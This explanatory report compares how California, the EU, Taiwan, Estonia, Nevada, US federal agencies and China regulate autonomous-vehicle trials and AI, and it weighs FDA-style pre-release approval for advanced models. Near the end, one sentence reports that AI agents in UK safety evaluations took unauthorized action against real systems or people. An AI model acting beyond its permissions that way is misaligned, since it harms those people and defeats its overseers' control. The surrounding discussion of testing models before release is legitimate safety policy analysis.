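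Companies must now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from driving reliably. Suppose that in one month a test driver takes over 30 times out of caution near schools, six times at roadworks and four times because a sensor failed. A company might have reported all 40 takeovers under the old rule but would report only four under the new one. The new figure is a better measure of the technology, and the rule no longer penalizes cautious drivers. But the company decides whether a malfunction caused each takeover, and industry asked for the change. The DMV will be able to check the count against other data it now collects, including collisions, miles driven, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck.

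The DMV can revoke a permit if testing poses an imminent hazard or an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define, according to Covington. Since 2026 it can also limit the number of vehicles or where, how fast and in what weather they drive. A company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation, and each modification requires new mileage and paperwork. California has nothing like the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

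### How the AI Act handles trials

One of the AI Act's two kinds of trial is the regulatory sandbox, which Article 57 requires every member state to have. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the authority. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report that the company can use in its conformity assessment. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no fines under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage it causes. Article 58 leaves the detailed arrangements to the Commission, and Article 59 lets companies in a sandbox reuse personal data for certain public purposes, including transport safety.

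Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers tests in real conditions outside a sandbox, for uses listed in Annex III. Suppose a company wants three employers to try out its program for ranking job applicants. It must send a test plan to the market surveillance authority and wait for approval. In most cases, it can treat 30 days without a reply as approval. It must also register the test and get each applicant's informed consent. The recruiters must be able to ignore or reverse the rankings. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it once by up to six more.

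| | California test permit | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Safety case; earlier test miles for the driverless phase | Test plan |
| Human control | Driver who can take over at once, until the driverless phase | Qualified people oversee the test and can disregard the output |
| People affected | Passengers choose to ride; other road users have no say | Informed consent, with an exception for some police uses |
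| Money for damage | Proof of $5 million | Ordinary liability law, with no duty to insure |
| Length | Two years, renewable | Six months, plus six |
| Reports | Collisions, system failures, stuck vehicles, hard braking, miles | Serious incidents |
| Stopping a trial | DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit | Company must suspend a test after a serious incident if it cannot reduce the risk; authority can suspend sandbox tests |
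| Benefit of finishing | Miles count toward a commercial permit | A sandbox exit report can support the conformity assessment |

Under Article 73, a company must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone died and two days if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Within these limits, the company must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the incident and its system.

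None of this yet applies to driverless cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle law and, for real-world tests, to Article 60a.

### Where the EU's trial rules came from

California and the EU both require a plan before the trial, a person who can intervene and reports of accidents, and both can stop the trial. Any regulator of risky trials would want these things, so the overlap is weak evidence that the EU borrowed from California. The AI Act lacks California's more distinctive conditions. It has no equivalent of the minimum test distance, the required sum to cover damages or the disengagement reports.

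The biggest difference between Article 60 of the EU AI Act and California's road test permits is consent. Under Article 60, an applicant can refuse to let a test program rank her, but nobody asks a pedestrian in San Francisco for consent before a test car approaches. If California had adopted the EU's rule, nobody could test cars on its streets. It therefore seems unlikely that Article 60 was modeled on road permits.

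The wording of Article 60 of the EU's AI Act suggests that its testing rules were modeled on medical law. People taking part in a test may withdraw "without any resulting detriment and without having to provide any justification". The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 uses the same words for participants in clinical investigations, the trials in which manufacturers test devices on people. Under both laws, the organizer registers the trial with a "Union-wide unique single identification number", and an organizer from outside the EU needs a legal representative within it. Both laws also call participants "subjects", even though the participants in an AI test may be job applicants.

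Copied phrases like these are much better evidence of borrowing than a shared interest in human oversight. The EU's 2014 regulation on drug trials also contains the withdrawal phrase, so it may be the original source, but the wording about the identification number matches device law. Medical trial rules are fully sectoral authorizations, because nobody may run a higher-risk device trial without permission. However, they are older rules that cover all kinds of devices and were not written for AI.

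The drafters did not copy device law's requirement that member states ensure injured patients can get compensation through insurance or a similar arrangement. Article 60 mentions only liability. A job applicant harmed by a test program can sue, but the startup responsible may have no money, whereas someone hit by a California test car can rely on the $5 million the state requires.

The Council also added real-world testing outside sandboxes late, in December 2022. The Commission's 2021 proposal had only sandboxes, an idea the UK's financial regulator had popularized from 2016. The text suggests that the drafters based the tests on a European model. They could have copied California's permits, which were by then eight years old and well known, but no known document links the permits to the tests.

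The AI Act does not appear to have influenced the DMV's rules either. The DMV explains its new definitions by citing industry comments, engineering standards and state statutes, not the AI Act.

### Taiwan: from two sandboxes to every sector

Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide written by the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li, describes two sandbox laws that Taiwan passed in 2018. The first, passed early in the year, was for financial technology. The second, passed at the end of the year, was for unmanned vehicles, including cars, aircraft and ships. Neither law regulates AI as such, though the vehicle law was partly meant to give companies a better environment for testing AI.

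The two laws work in much the same way. A company applies to the Financial Supervisory Commission for finance or the Ministry of Economic Affairs for vehicles. If the authority approves, the company can run its experiment with exemptions from certain licensing rules and legal liabilities. Afterwards the authority examines the results and, if they are good, reviews the existing rules and amends them to make the activity legal. The company may still need an ordinary license before it can offer the service to the public.

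In Taiwan, an experiment is meant to inform the regulator as well as the company, through a review of existing rules. In California, a successful test brings the company closer to its own commercial permit, but the DMV has no duty to reconsider the law.

The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, extends the idea of supervised trials to every field. Each sector's authority may "establish or enhance" environments for experiments with AI products and services. The word "enhance" implies that some already exist, most likely the 2018 sandboxes.

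| | 2018 sandbox laws | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Finance; unmanned vehicles | Any sector |
| Who runs the trials | One named authority for each law | Each sector's own authority |
| What is allowed | Experiments that the authority has approved | Research, development and application of AI |
| Relief for the company | Exemptions from certain licensing rules and liabilities | None in the provision itself |
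| After the trial | Authority reviews results and may amend rules | Left to each authority |

The general law therefore covers more fields than the vehicle law but gives companies less freedom from existing rules. Suppose a hospital wants to test a program that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The health ministry could set up a trial under the AI Basic Act. But if a statute requires a doctor to make that decision, the Act's general permission to create experimental environments probably does not let the ministry suspend the statute. The vehicle law does contain exemptions from statutory requirements. Health, education and employment authorities may need their own sandbox laws before their trials can receive exemptions like those for buses.

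Taiwan's 2018 sandbox laws could plausibly have influenced its general AI law. They came more than seven years earlier, and the general law also uses sandboxes and seems to refer to existing schemes. But sandboxes had become common by 2026, and the EU had put them in its AI Act in 2024, so Taiwan's legislators also had foreign examples. If the 2018 laws did serve as a model, the finance law may have mattered as much as the vehicle law, since it came first and works in much the same way.

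Taiwan's vehicle trials have produced more operating experience than legal change. Companies have mainly used them to run self-driving buses and shuttles on fixed routes. A year of safe service shows that a bus works on its route, but to show that the sandbox works, Taiwan would need to identify a traffic rule that it amended because of a trial. Lee and Li's description of the procedure does not establish that this has happened. The extension to other sectors therefore rests more on the appeal of the method than on proven results from the roads.

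### Estonia: waiting for a law on every algorithm

Estonia began testing self-driving buses in Tallinn in 2017. A government task force on self-driving vehicles concluded that its remit was too narrow. The question of who pays when software causes harm is the same whether it drives a bus, approves a loan or reads a scan. The task force's conclusion started a debate on a general liability law for AI, which Estonians called the "kratt law" after a folklore servant made from hay or old household items.

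The debate moved quickly away from sector rules. Invest in Estonia, the country's investment agency, reported in *AI and the Kratt momentum* (2018) that opinion was leaning toward general liability for algorithms, and it expected a bill in parliament by June 2019. The most discussed idea was to give algorithms their own legal status, similar to that of companies.

In 2019, experts advised against a single AI law, and parliament never passed one. The existing principle that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does could cover most cases, and legislators could amend individual laws where it did not. Giving algorithms legal personality would also have left open who pays damages, since people would still have had to provide the money.

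In the meantime, the economic affairs ministry allowed tests of self-driving vehicles only with a safety operator on board, and the justice ministry had yet to produce the main rules for such vehicles, bne IntelliNews reported after a car and a self-driving bus crashed in Tallinn. Some commentators complained that Estonia had allowed the buses onto the road before the main rules were in place.

The crash gives a better idea of what was missing. The car had pulled out in front of the bus, which had the right of way. The bus operator's insurer said it would pay as usual if it was clear which vehicle had caused the collision, whether or not a vehicle had a driver. But neither side knew how to record the accident, and the bus operator couldn't help, so the car's driver called the police. Estonia could have solved that problem with a short rule on accident reports for driverless vehicles, without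 a theory of algorithmic liability.

More complicated crashes would raise harder questions, for example if a software update and a badly maintained sensor both contributed. Even so, legislators could have passed an operator liability rule for self-driving vehicles only and returned to other algorithms later. Estonia opened its roads to self-driving vehicles in 2026, nine years after the first tests, without a kratt law, so the general law was not needed to open them.

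By then Estonia had a general AI law anyway, the EU AI Act, but it covers safety and rights, not who pays damages. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw it. Neither Estonia nor the EU has adopted the general liability law that the task force's work inspired.

In this case, test permits led people to ask for a general law but did not supply its content. The prospect of that law then delayed the sector's own rules.

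### Nevada: a definition of AI that lasted two years

In 2011, Nevada defined AI in the country's first act on self-driving cars, more than a decade before the EU wrote a definition into law. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Artificial intelligence defined* (2011) described AI as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". The act defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used AI, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself.

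The legal scholar Ryan Calo criticized Nevada's bill while it was still before the legislature. In *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, he called its definition of an autonomous vehicle "unclear, even circular", because automation is a matter of degree. A Lexus already on sale could park itself, and surely the legislators did not mean to make its owner get it certified. The bill's definition of AI did not help draw the line, since cruise control also uses a computer to do something human drivers do, holding a steady speed.

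Carmakers had the same complaint. In 2013 they supported Senate Bill 313, which replaced the old approach with "autonomous technology", meaning technology that can drive a vehicle without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Legislators then excluded features including blind spot detection, emergency braking, parking assistance and lane keeping, unless such systems together let the car drive unmonitored. Alfredo Alonso, a lobbyist for the carmakers, told legislators that the aim was to exclude driver assistance, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2013). The bill passed with one dissenting vote across the two chambers and took effect on 1 July 2013 (Nevada Legislature's *SB313* (2013)).

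The definition of AI almost certainly disappeared at the same time. The state's code records that Senate Bill 313 repealed the companion definition of "sensors" (Nevada Revised Statutes' *"Sensors" defined* (2015)). The bill also rewrote the definition of "autonomous vehicle," which had relied on the term AI, and by 2017 the chapter's list of defined terms no longer included AI. Witnesses at the two hearings on the bill argued about which cars the law should cover and never mentioned the AI definition. Legislators seem to have dropped it because it no longer had a purpose, not because they thought it described AI badly.

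Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) replaced "autonomous technology" with "automated driving system", a term from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International that grades automation from 0 to 5. The law covers levels 3 to 5, from systems that drive but may ask a person to take over, to systems that can drive anywhere. The state motor vehicle department can adopt later versions of the standard by regulation, so the terms can change without a new act. The bill also removed the words "artificial-intelligence software" from the law on using phones while driving, where they had remained.

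| Year | Term in Nevada law | A car that parks itself | A car that drives itself but may ask a person to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | AI, sensors and satellite positioning | Unclear | Probably covered |
| 2013 | Autonomous technology | Excluded by name | Covered if nobody needs to monitor it |
| 2017 | Automated driving system, levels 3 to 5 | Not covered | Covered (level 3) |

No general AI law in the EU, South Korea, Taiwan or Colorado uses Nevada's 2011 wording. The EU's law and Colorado's 2024 act describe a "machine-based" system that infers outputs from its inputs, following a definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. South Korea's act is closer to Nevada's wording, since it defines AI as the electronic realization of human intellectual abilities such as learning and reasoning. But researchers had compared machines with people since they coined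 the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, so South Korea had no need to get the idea from Nevada. Nevada Legislature's *AB325*, a later bill on the use of AI in emergencies, uses "machine-based system" rather than the 2011 wording.

Other parts of the permit did spread, but only to other states' vehicle laws. Nevada's motor vehicle department at first asked testers for a $1 million bond. The carmakers wanted $5 million, the figure in Florida's and California's laws, partly to keep hobbyists from converting cars in their garages. They told senators that they wanted Nevada's rules on testing and liability to parallel those states' laws, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013). Nevada adopted the $5 million figure, which is still in the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The hearing records prove this borrowing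 because the carmakers named the laws they wanted Nevada to follow.

Nevada also dealt with a version of Estonia's problem in a few lines. Under its 2017 act, the driver of a level 3 vehicle for the purposes of traffic law is the person who switches the system on. At levels 4 and 5, that person is the driver only if they also own the vehicle. This lets police and courts apply most traffic rules without deciding the legal status of an algorithm, though the rule does not settle who pays damages after every crash.

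### Why some trial schemes spread and others did not

Taiwan could extend its scheme because it is mostly procedure. A company applies, an authority supervises the experiment, and the authority then reconsiders its rules. A hospital or a school can follow the same steps. California's permit consists largely of conditions about driving, such as a person at the wheel, test miles and reports of system failures. Without these, little remains except a duty to get permission first and report accidents, which legislators could devise without the permit as a model. Medical trial rules are harder to extend than Taiwan's scheme but easier than California's permit. Informed consent and the right to withdraw were written for patients, but they make sense for anyone a company can identify and ask.

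The outcome also depends on whom the change affects. Taiwan's AI Basic Act gives authorities an option and puts no duties on companies, so nobody had much reason to oppose wider trials. In Nevada, the carmakers with the most at stake wanted the law to cover fewer cars. Precise engineering terms achieved this, and nobody defended the broad definition of AI. Estonia's general law would have changed the liability of everyone who used an algorithm, including banks and hospitals that had never asked for a test permit. Supporters had to win the argument over general liability before they could get a rule for cars.

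The last difference is whether the sector had to wait for a general law. Taiwan kept its two sandbox laws running while it prepared a general act, so a delay to the act would not have held up the bus trials. Estonia made full access to the roads depend on a law that might never pass. A government can hold a broad debate and still issue narrow rules, as long as it is prepared to amend them later. Nevada amended its rules twice in six years, and the amendments were easy to make because so few companies held licenses.

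These explanations fit the cases, but there are too few cases to test them against each other. Taiwan is the only one in which a trial scheme for vehicles widened into a general AI law, and it might have adopted the same provision without the vehicle trials, because of its finance sandbox or foreign examples.

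## Using existing regulators in place of a general AI law

Estonia delayed its rules for self-driving cars to wait for a general law on algorithms. The United States has no general federal AI law and instead relies on existing regulators. The FAA regulates drones, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration regulates vehicles, the FDA regulates medical software, and the states cover some of what these agencies don't. Those sector rules may be why Congress has not passed a general law, or Congress may have been unable to agree on one.

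### Drones under one federal agency

Congress put the national airspace under federal control long before drones existed. States and cities can regulate ground activity, such as where a drone may take off, but not flight safety. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring drones into that airspace, and the agency has done so in phases, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*.

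The FAA first allowed commercial drone flights by exempting individual companies. A film company, for example, had to petition the agency, describe its drone and planned flights, and show that the flights would be safe. The FAA granted the first exemptions in September 2014 and more than 5,000 in about two years. In August 2016 it replaced most of these case-by-case exemptions with a standing rule, Part 107. Anyone who passed a written test could then fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for business without petitioning, if they kept it in sight and generally below 400 feet. Flights outside those limits still needed a waiver.

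The next rule, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Congress gave the FAA four months from May 2024 to propose it, but the agency took until August 2025. The final rule is due by 7 December 2026. The aviation journalist Matt Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that on 3 December the rule was still under White House review, where it had been since 10 July.

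One dispute is over right of way. The FAA's proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, except near airports, in the busiest airspace and over the most crowded areas. The agency reopened public comment on this issue in January 2026, and congressional auditors later found gaps in its planning for avoiding collisions.

Drone regulation is a good example of narrow permissions growing into broader law, though that law still covers only drones. The same agency handled the petitions, the waivers and the rules, so it could learn from each stage, and no state had a competing system.

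### Cars, drivers and states

The federal government and the states have split responsibility for cars since 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for how vehicles perform, and a state may not enforce a different standard for the same aspect of performance. States license drivers, register vehicles and write traffic laws.

An automated driving system is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job. NHTSA had no standard for how well a car drives, so when companies wanted to test on public roads in the early 2010s, states could issue permits without contradicting a federal rule. Nevada and California did so, and California's test permits still work somewhat like a learner's permit, since companies must show that the software can drive well enough before it operates without a human driver.

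NHTSA's 2026 proposals still follow the old division. One would let vehicles that no human will ever drive omit the brake pedal and hand brake, but would keep the existing limits on stopping distance. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), the agency wrote that whether the software brakes at the right moment is "an independent question". Other proposals would exempt vehicles without manual controls from rules on showing the gear position and clearing the windshield, since no driver needs to see through it. The tire label also needs a new rule, because the current one requires it to be on the "driver's side".

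A company whose design does not meet such a standard needs an exemption in the meantime. Zoox, which builds vehicles without manual controls, has an exemption that lets it operate but not charge for rides. In September 2025 it applied for another kind that would allow paid service with a limited number of vehicles for a limited time. NHTSA had not decided on that application by late June 2026.

Federal regulators have started to look at how autonomous vehicles drive. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in Texas involving Avride's self-driving cars, and questioned how competently the software changed lanes and responded to other vehicles. Such investigations follow crashes, and are far from testing a system before it goes on the road. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration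 was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave in traffic. If NHTSA adopts them, it will regulate driving behavior, which it had left to the states.

In June it also withdrew one alternative, AV STEP, a voluntary federal program for autonomous vehicles that the Biden administration had proposed in its last days. Judging by the industry's comments, few companies would have joined, and safety advocates thought a voluntary program was too weak.

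The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates how interstate truck companies operate, so the truck developer Aurora needed federal relief from a rule on warning lights that got in the way of driverless trucks. FMCSA refused in 2024, and Aurora sued. Aurora dropped the suit in October 2025, and in January 2026 the agency granted a temporary waiver that other operators can also use. Aurora has asked for a five-year exemption.

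| Activity | Who regulates the product | Who regulates the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Drone delivery | FAA | FAA |
| Robotaxi service | NHTSA | States |
| Interstate driverless trucking | NHTSA | Mainly FMCSA |
| Reading brain scans with software | FDA | States, which license doctors |
| Hiring with software | No approval agency | Federal and state employment law |

### Two federal bills and two very different votes

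In January 2026, Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. It would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers would need a safety case, a type of structured argument that California now also requires.

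The bill would also override some state law. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, states could no longer enforce laws that block a company from making or selling a self-driving system that has the required federal safety case. They would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspection, insurance, consumer protection and the environment, and people could still sue for injuries under common law. This roughly preserves the traditional division in which the federal government regulates vehicles and states regulate drivers, but state operating permits don't fit clearly on either side. A company could argue that refusing a permit amounts to blocking sales, while a state could argue that it is only regulating traffic. The bill would also stop states from requiring some crash reports from manufacturers, which might affect the data that California collects.

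A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) describes a split along party lines, with Democrats objecting that it was too early to displace state safety authority. An industry group representing Waymo and other companies supported the bill, while unions opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

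On 22 May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with the first federal framework for driverless trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarizes the framework, though its title mistakes the committee vote for passage by the full House. The transportation department would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. School buses and trucks carrying hazardous materials would still need a person on board. Existing federal preemption of state truck safety rules would extend to driverless trucks.

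Democrats on one committee accepted for trucks something close to what Democrats on another had rejected for cars. This was partly because a federal agency already regulated interstate truck operations, so the truck bill took little power from the states. The car bill would have weakened state regulators of driving before a federal regulator was ready. The comparison is imperfect because the truck provisions were a small part of a popular spending bill and included protections that drivers' unions could welcome.

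Neither bill had passed the full House by the end of June. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states were still writing their own truck rules in August, and that the move from tests to deployment was meeting public wariness and lawsuits. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

### The White House framework of March 2026

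States also moved first on general AI law. Colorado passed its first act in 2024, and California followed in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, which imposes transparency duties on developers of the largest AI models. The Trump administration has tried several ways to prevent more such laws.

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration urged Congress to suspend certain state AI laws, and Congress declined. In December the president signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. The department had not published the list as of 27 March, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026).

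The framework, a four-page set of nonbinding recommendations for legislation, came out on 20 March. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to limit states' power to regulate how companies develop models. The White House also wanted limits on developers' liability for other people's unlawful use of their systems. States would keep their general police powers, their zoning authority, generally applicable laws that protect children, and the right to set rules for their own use of AI.

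The administration believes Congress should not create a new AI regulator. Existing federal agencies would regulate AI instead, and companies would get regulatory sandboxes. Crossan and colleagues take this to mean that the FDA and the other health agencies would continue to regulate AI in health care.

If existing regulators took the place of a general AI law, the effect on an individual would depend on whether a federal agency already covers the decision. If Congress overrode Colorado's 2026 act as an undue burden, a patient whose scan goes through an AI program would lose little, because the FDA already oversees the program and the act exempts it. Someone refused a loan would still get the notice that federal credit law requires, but could lose the right to ask for human review. A rejected job applicant would lose the most, because federal law forbids discrimination in hiring but gives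 her no general right to learn what the software did or to have a person review the decision.

### Sector precedent or federalism?

The framework relies on existing sector regulators, so it would be impossible without them. However, three comparisons suggest that these older regimes did not cause the proposal.

Strong sector regulators evidently do not prevent a general AI law. The EU passed one even though its vehicle approval, aviation certification and medical device law were already at least as developed as their American counterparts.

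The administration's general preference for deregulation may be a simpler explanation for its opposition to a new AI regulator. A January 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation, and on 3 June 2026 NHTSA published 14 rules that removed obsolete text from its vehicle standards and related regulations. The administration would probably have opposed a new AI regulator even if the FDA and the FAA had been doing badly.

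Congress has also stalled on self-driving cars, even though it could have built on the vehicle standards NHTSA has set for decades. The SELF DRIVE Act cleared its subcommittee by only one vote. The dispute over preempting state law is much the same for cars as for AI generally. On the day the White House published its framework, Representative Don Beyer and four other Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December executive order and block a moratorium on state AI laws. Democrats doubt that the federal government would replace the state protections it removed.

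Federalism and a divided Congress explain most of what happened. States can legislate on employment, consumer protection and insurance without waiting for Congress, which could not agree on when to stop them. But the same constitution applies to drones, and federalism alone doesn't explain why states never took the lead there. Congress had already given all drone regulation to one agency. It had not done so for general AI law, so whoever acted first could regulate it, much as with automated driving in 2011.

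Sector precedent explains only the form of the White House's alternative to a general AI law, which is to rely on existing regulators. An administration that wants no new regulator can cite the FDA, the FAA and other agencies as proof that AI will still be regulated. That argument works well for medical scans and drones, but poorly for hiring software, which no agency approves, and for general-purpose models, which belong to no sector.

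### Proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department

By late 2026 several members of Congress wanted a new AI regulator, which the White House had advised against. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had still been seeking a compromise. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. It would also have written existing federal programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, published principles for AI legislation that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing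 role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Three stronger proposals were before Congress on 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a change for Trahan, who sponsors one of the bills.

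| Proposal | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Trahan's FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for unintended actions by models, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures start after 18 months |

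These proposals depart from the sector approach because the product they target does not belong to any one sector. But the Commerce Department already houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and a regulator in the same department could take over its staff and methods.

Schiff's bill is the closest to sectoral authorization. It would prohibit the release of an advanced model until the government approves it, much like the sale of a new drug.

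### What the FDA needs before it can judge a product

The FDA can decide on a medical product because three things are in place, and the brain-scan program it cleared in November 2025 shows all three.

The program's maker stated a use for it, which determined what the agency needed to test and what the clearance covered. The maker also had measurable endpoints, because experts can determine whether a scan shows bleeding. It had to produce evidence because the agency could refuse clearance, and selling the program without clearance was illegal.

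A general-purpose model has no stated use in this sense, which is also why it fits poorly with the EU's conformity assessment. Listing forbidden uses does not solve the problem, because the permitted uses are nearly unlimited.

Endpoints exist for some model abilities, such as answering medical exam questions, but they are much harder to find for rare and serious harm. If a test finds no failures in n independent tries, then by a standard rule of thumb, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that a model gives dangerous help less than once in 100,000 requests, a tester would need about 300,000 tries without a failure. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but people who want to misuse a model look for requests that work instead of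 sending typical ones.

The third element, the power to refuse, is missing because Congress has not created it, not because the technology prevents it. Congress could do so by passing a bill like Schiff's, but the agency would then have to work out for itself what to measure and for which purpose.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that approval regulation, applied in a simple way, would be a poor fit for the most advanced AI models.

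- It is hard to define the regulated product. A company may adjust a model after release, connect it to new tools or build it into another service, and at some point it has made something that the regulator never saw.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms. A drug trial can miss a side effect, but it starts from a known disease and a fairly well understood human body.
- The risks may spread. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while an AI system can harm people who never used it.
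- Several parties share the work. One company trains the model, another adapts it and a third puts it in front of customers, so a license for the first may not control the others.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made the opposite case in *Safe before sale* (2023). They wanted regulators of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, to learn from the FDA. Developers would have to prove safety before release, and regulators would see the evidence directly and continue checks afterwards. On this view, the FDA's main strength is putting the burden of proof on the company, which does not require the product to have a single use.

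Another reply is that a regulator could ask developers for a list of hazards instead of a stated use. It would ask whether the model gives substantial help with, say, making a biological weapon, and would not have to decide whether the model is good for everything. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that capabilities are suitable for this because evaluators can test them before release, whereas authorities can act on a forbidden use only once somebody has engaged in it. They mention that organizations such as METR and Apollo Research already run such tests.

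But none of the prohibitions they found in 20 jurisdictions specifies the capability level at which it takes effect. Outside evaluators depend on voluntary access, which they say is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Testing can also be risky. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people.

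Approval by hazard seems workable for a short list of grave dangers, if a legislature gives a regulator the power to refuse approval and the time to test. It only partly answers Carpenter and Ezell's first objection, because the regulator would still have to decide when an altered model needs a new approval. It does little to answer their second, because a list can include only hazards that someone has thought of. It would also cover much less than FDA approval, which weighs benefits against risks for a particular use. A model that passed a weapons test could still rank job applicants unfairly, so approval for general-purpose models would not replace sector regulators or laws like Colorado's.

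### China's registry

China also has no general AI law, but its narrow rules come from the central government, mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The agency wrote its main AI rules with other ministries and reused the same registry in each one.

The registry began with a regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. It applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, such as a news feed. Providers must file details within ten working days of launch, including the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report. In January 2023, a regulation on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as generated faces and voices) introduced the same filing requirement for providers with this kind of influence. The interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require these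 providers to file as well and also require a security assessment.

The two later rules refer to the 2022 regulation by name for the filing procedure, so they certainly borrowed it. This was easy because the agency already had the forms, website and staff, and companies that had filed before knew what to do. Path dependence predicts this kind of learning. However, a filing is not a permit, and the registry started as a rule on algorithms, so it is at most closely related to sectoral authorization.

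In China, one regulator could extend a procedure from news feeds to chatbots because it treated both as internet services. In the United States, California could not hand its permit system to NHTSA, and NHTSA's standards are no use to an agency concerned with hiring.

China has not yet written this procedure into a general law. Its cabinet, the State Council, put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. Legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a provision on AI that supports research and calls for ethical rules and better risk monitoring. When the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, China still had no general AI law. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment expected that narrow rules could become building blocks for a general law, which remains possible. The registry may have made a general law less urgent by covering the services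 that worry the government most. Officials may equally have held back to avoid burdening an industry they want to grow. The legislative plans contain no explanation.

### Sector rules in 20 jurisdictions

In an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer of their own, including the EU, the UK, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, India and Kenya. The sample excludes the United States and China.

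Five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction for instruments published by 30 July 2026, from statutes to guidance and draft bills. They included an instrument if it defined general-purpose AI or a subclass such as generative AI, or if it dealt with risks specific to such models. They then extracted its provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a completed search had found nothing. Experts on each jurisdiction checked the results.

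One study found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions. Sector instruments accounted for 25 of the instruments and 97 of the provisions, about a quarter of each. They came from ten jurisdictions: Australia, Brazil, France, India, Israel, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. Financial services had the most provisions (21), followed by digital services (17) and criminal law (12).

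Outside the EU, the study counts 59 binding provisions, at least 30 of which are in sector law. Brazil has 18 of these and the UK has 12, in laws such as Brazil's rules for courts and elections and the UK's Online Safety Act. Most of the general instruments elsewhere are guidance, strategies or bills.

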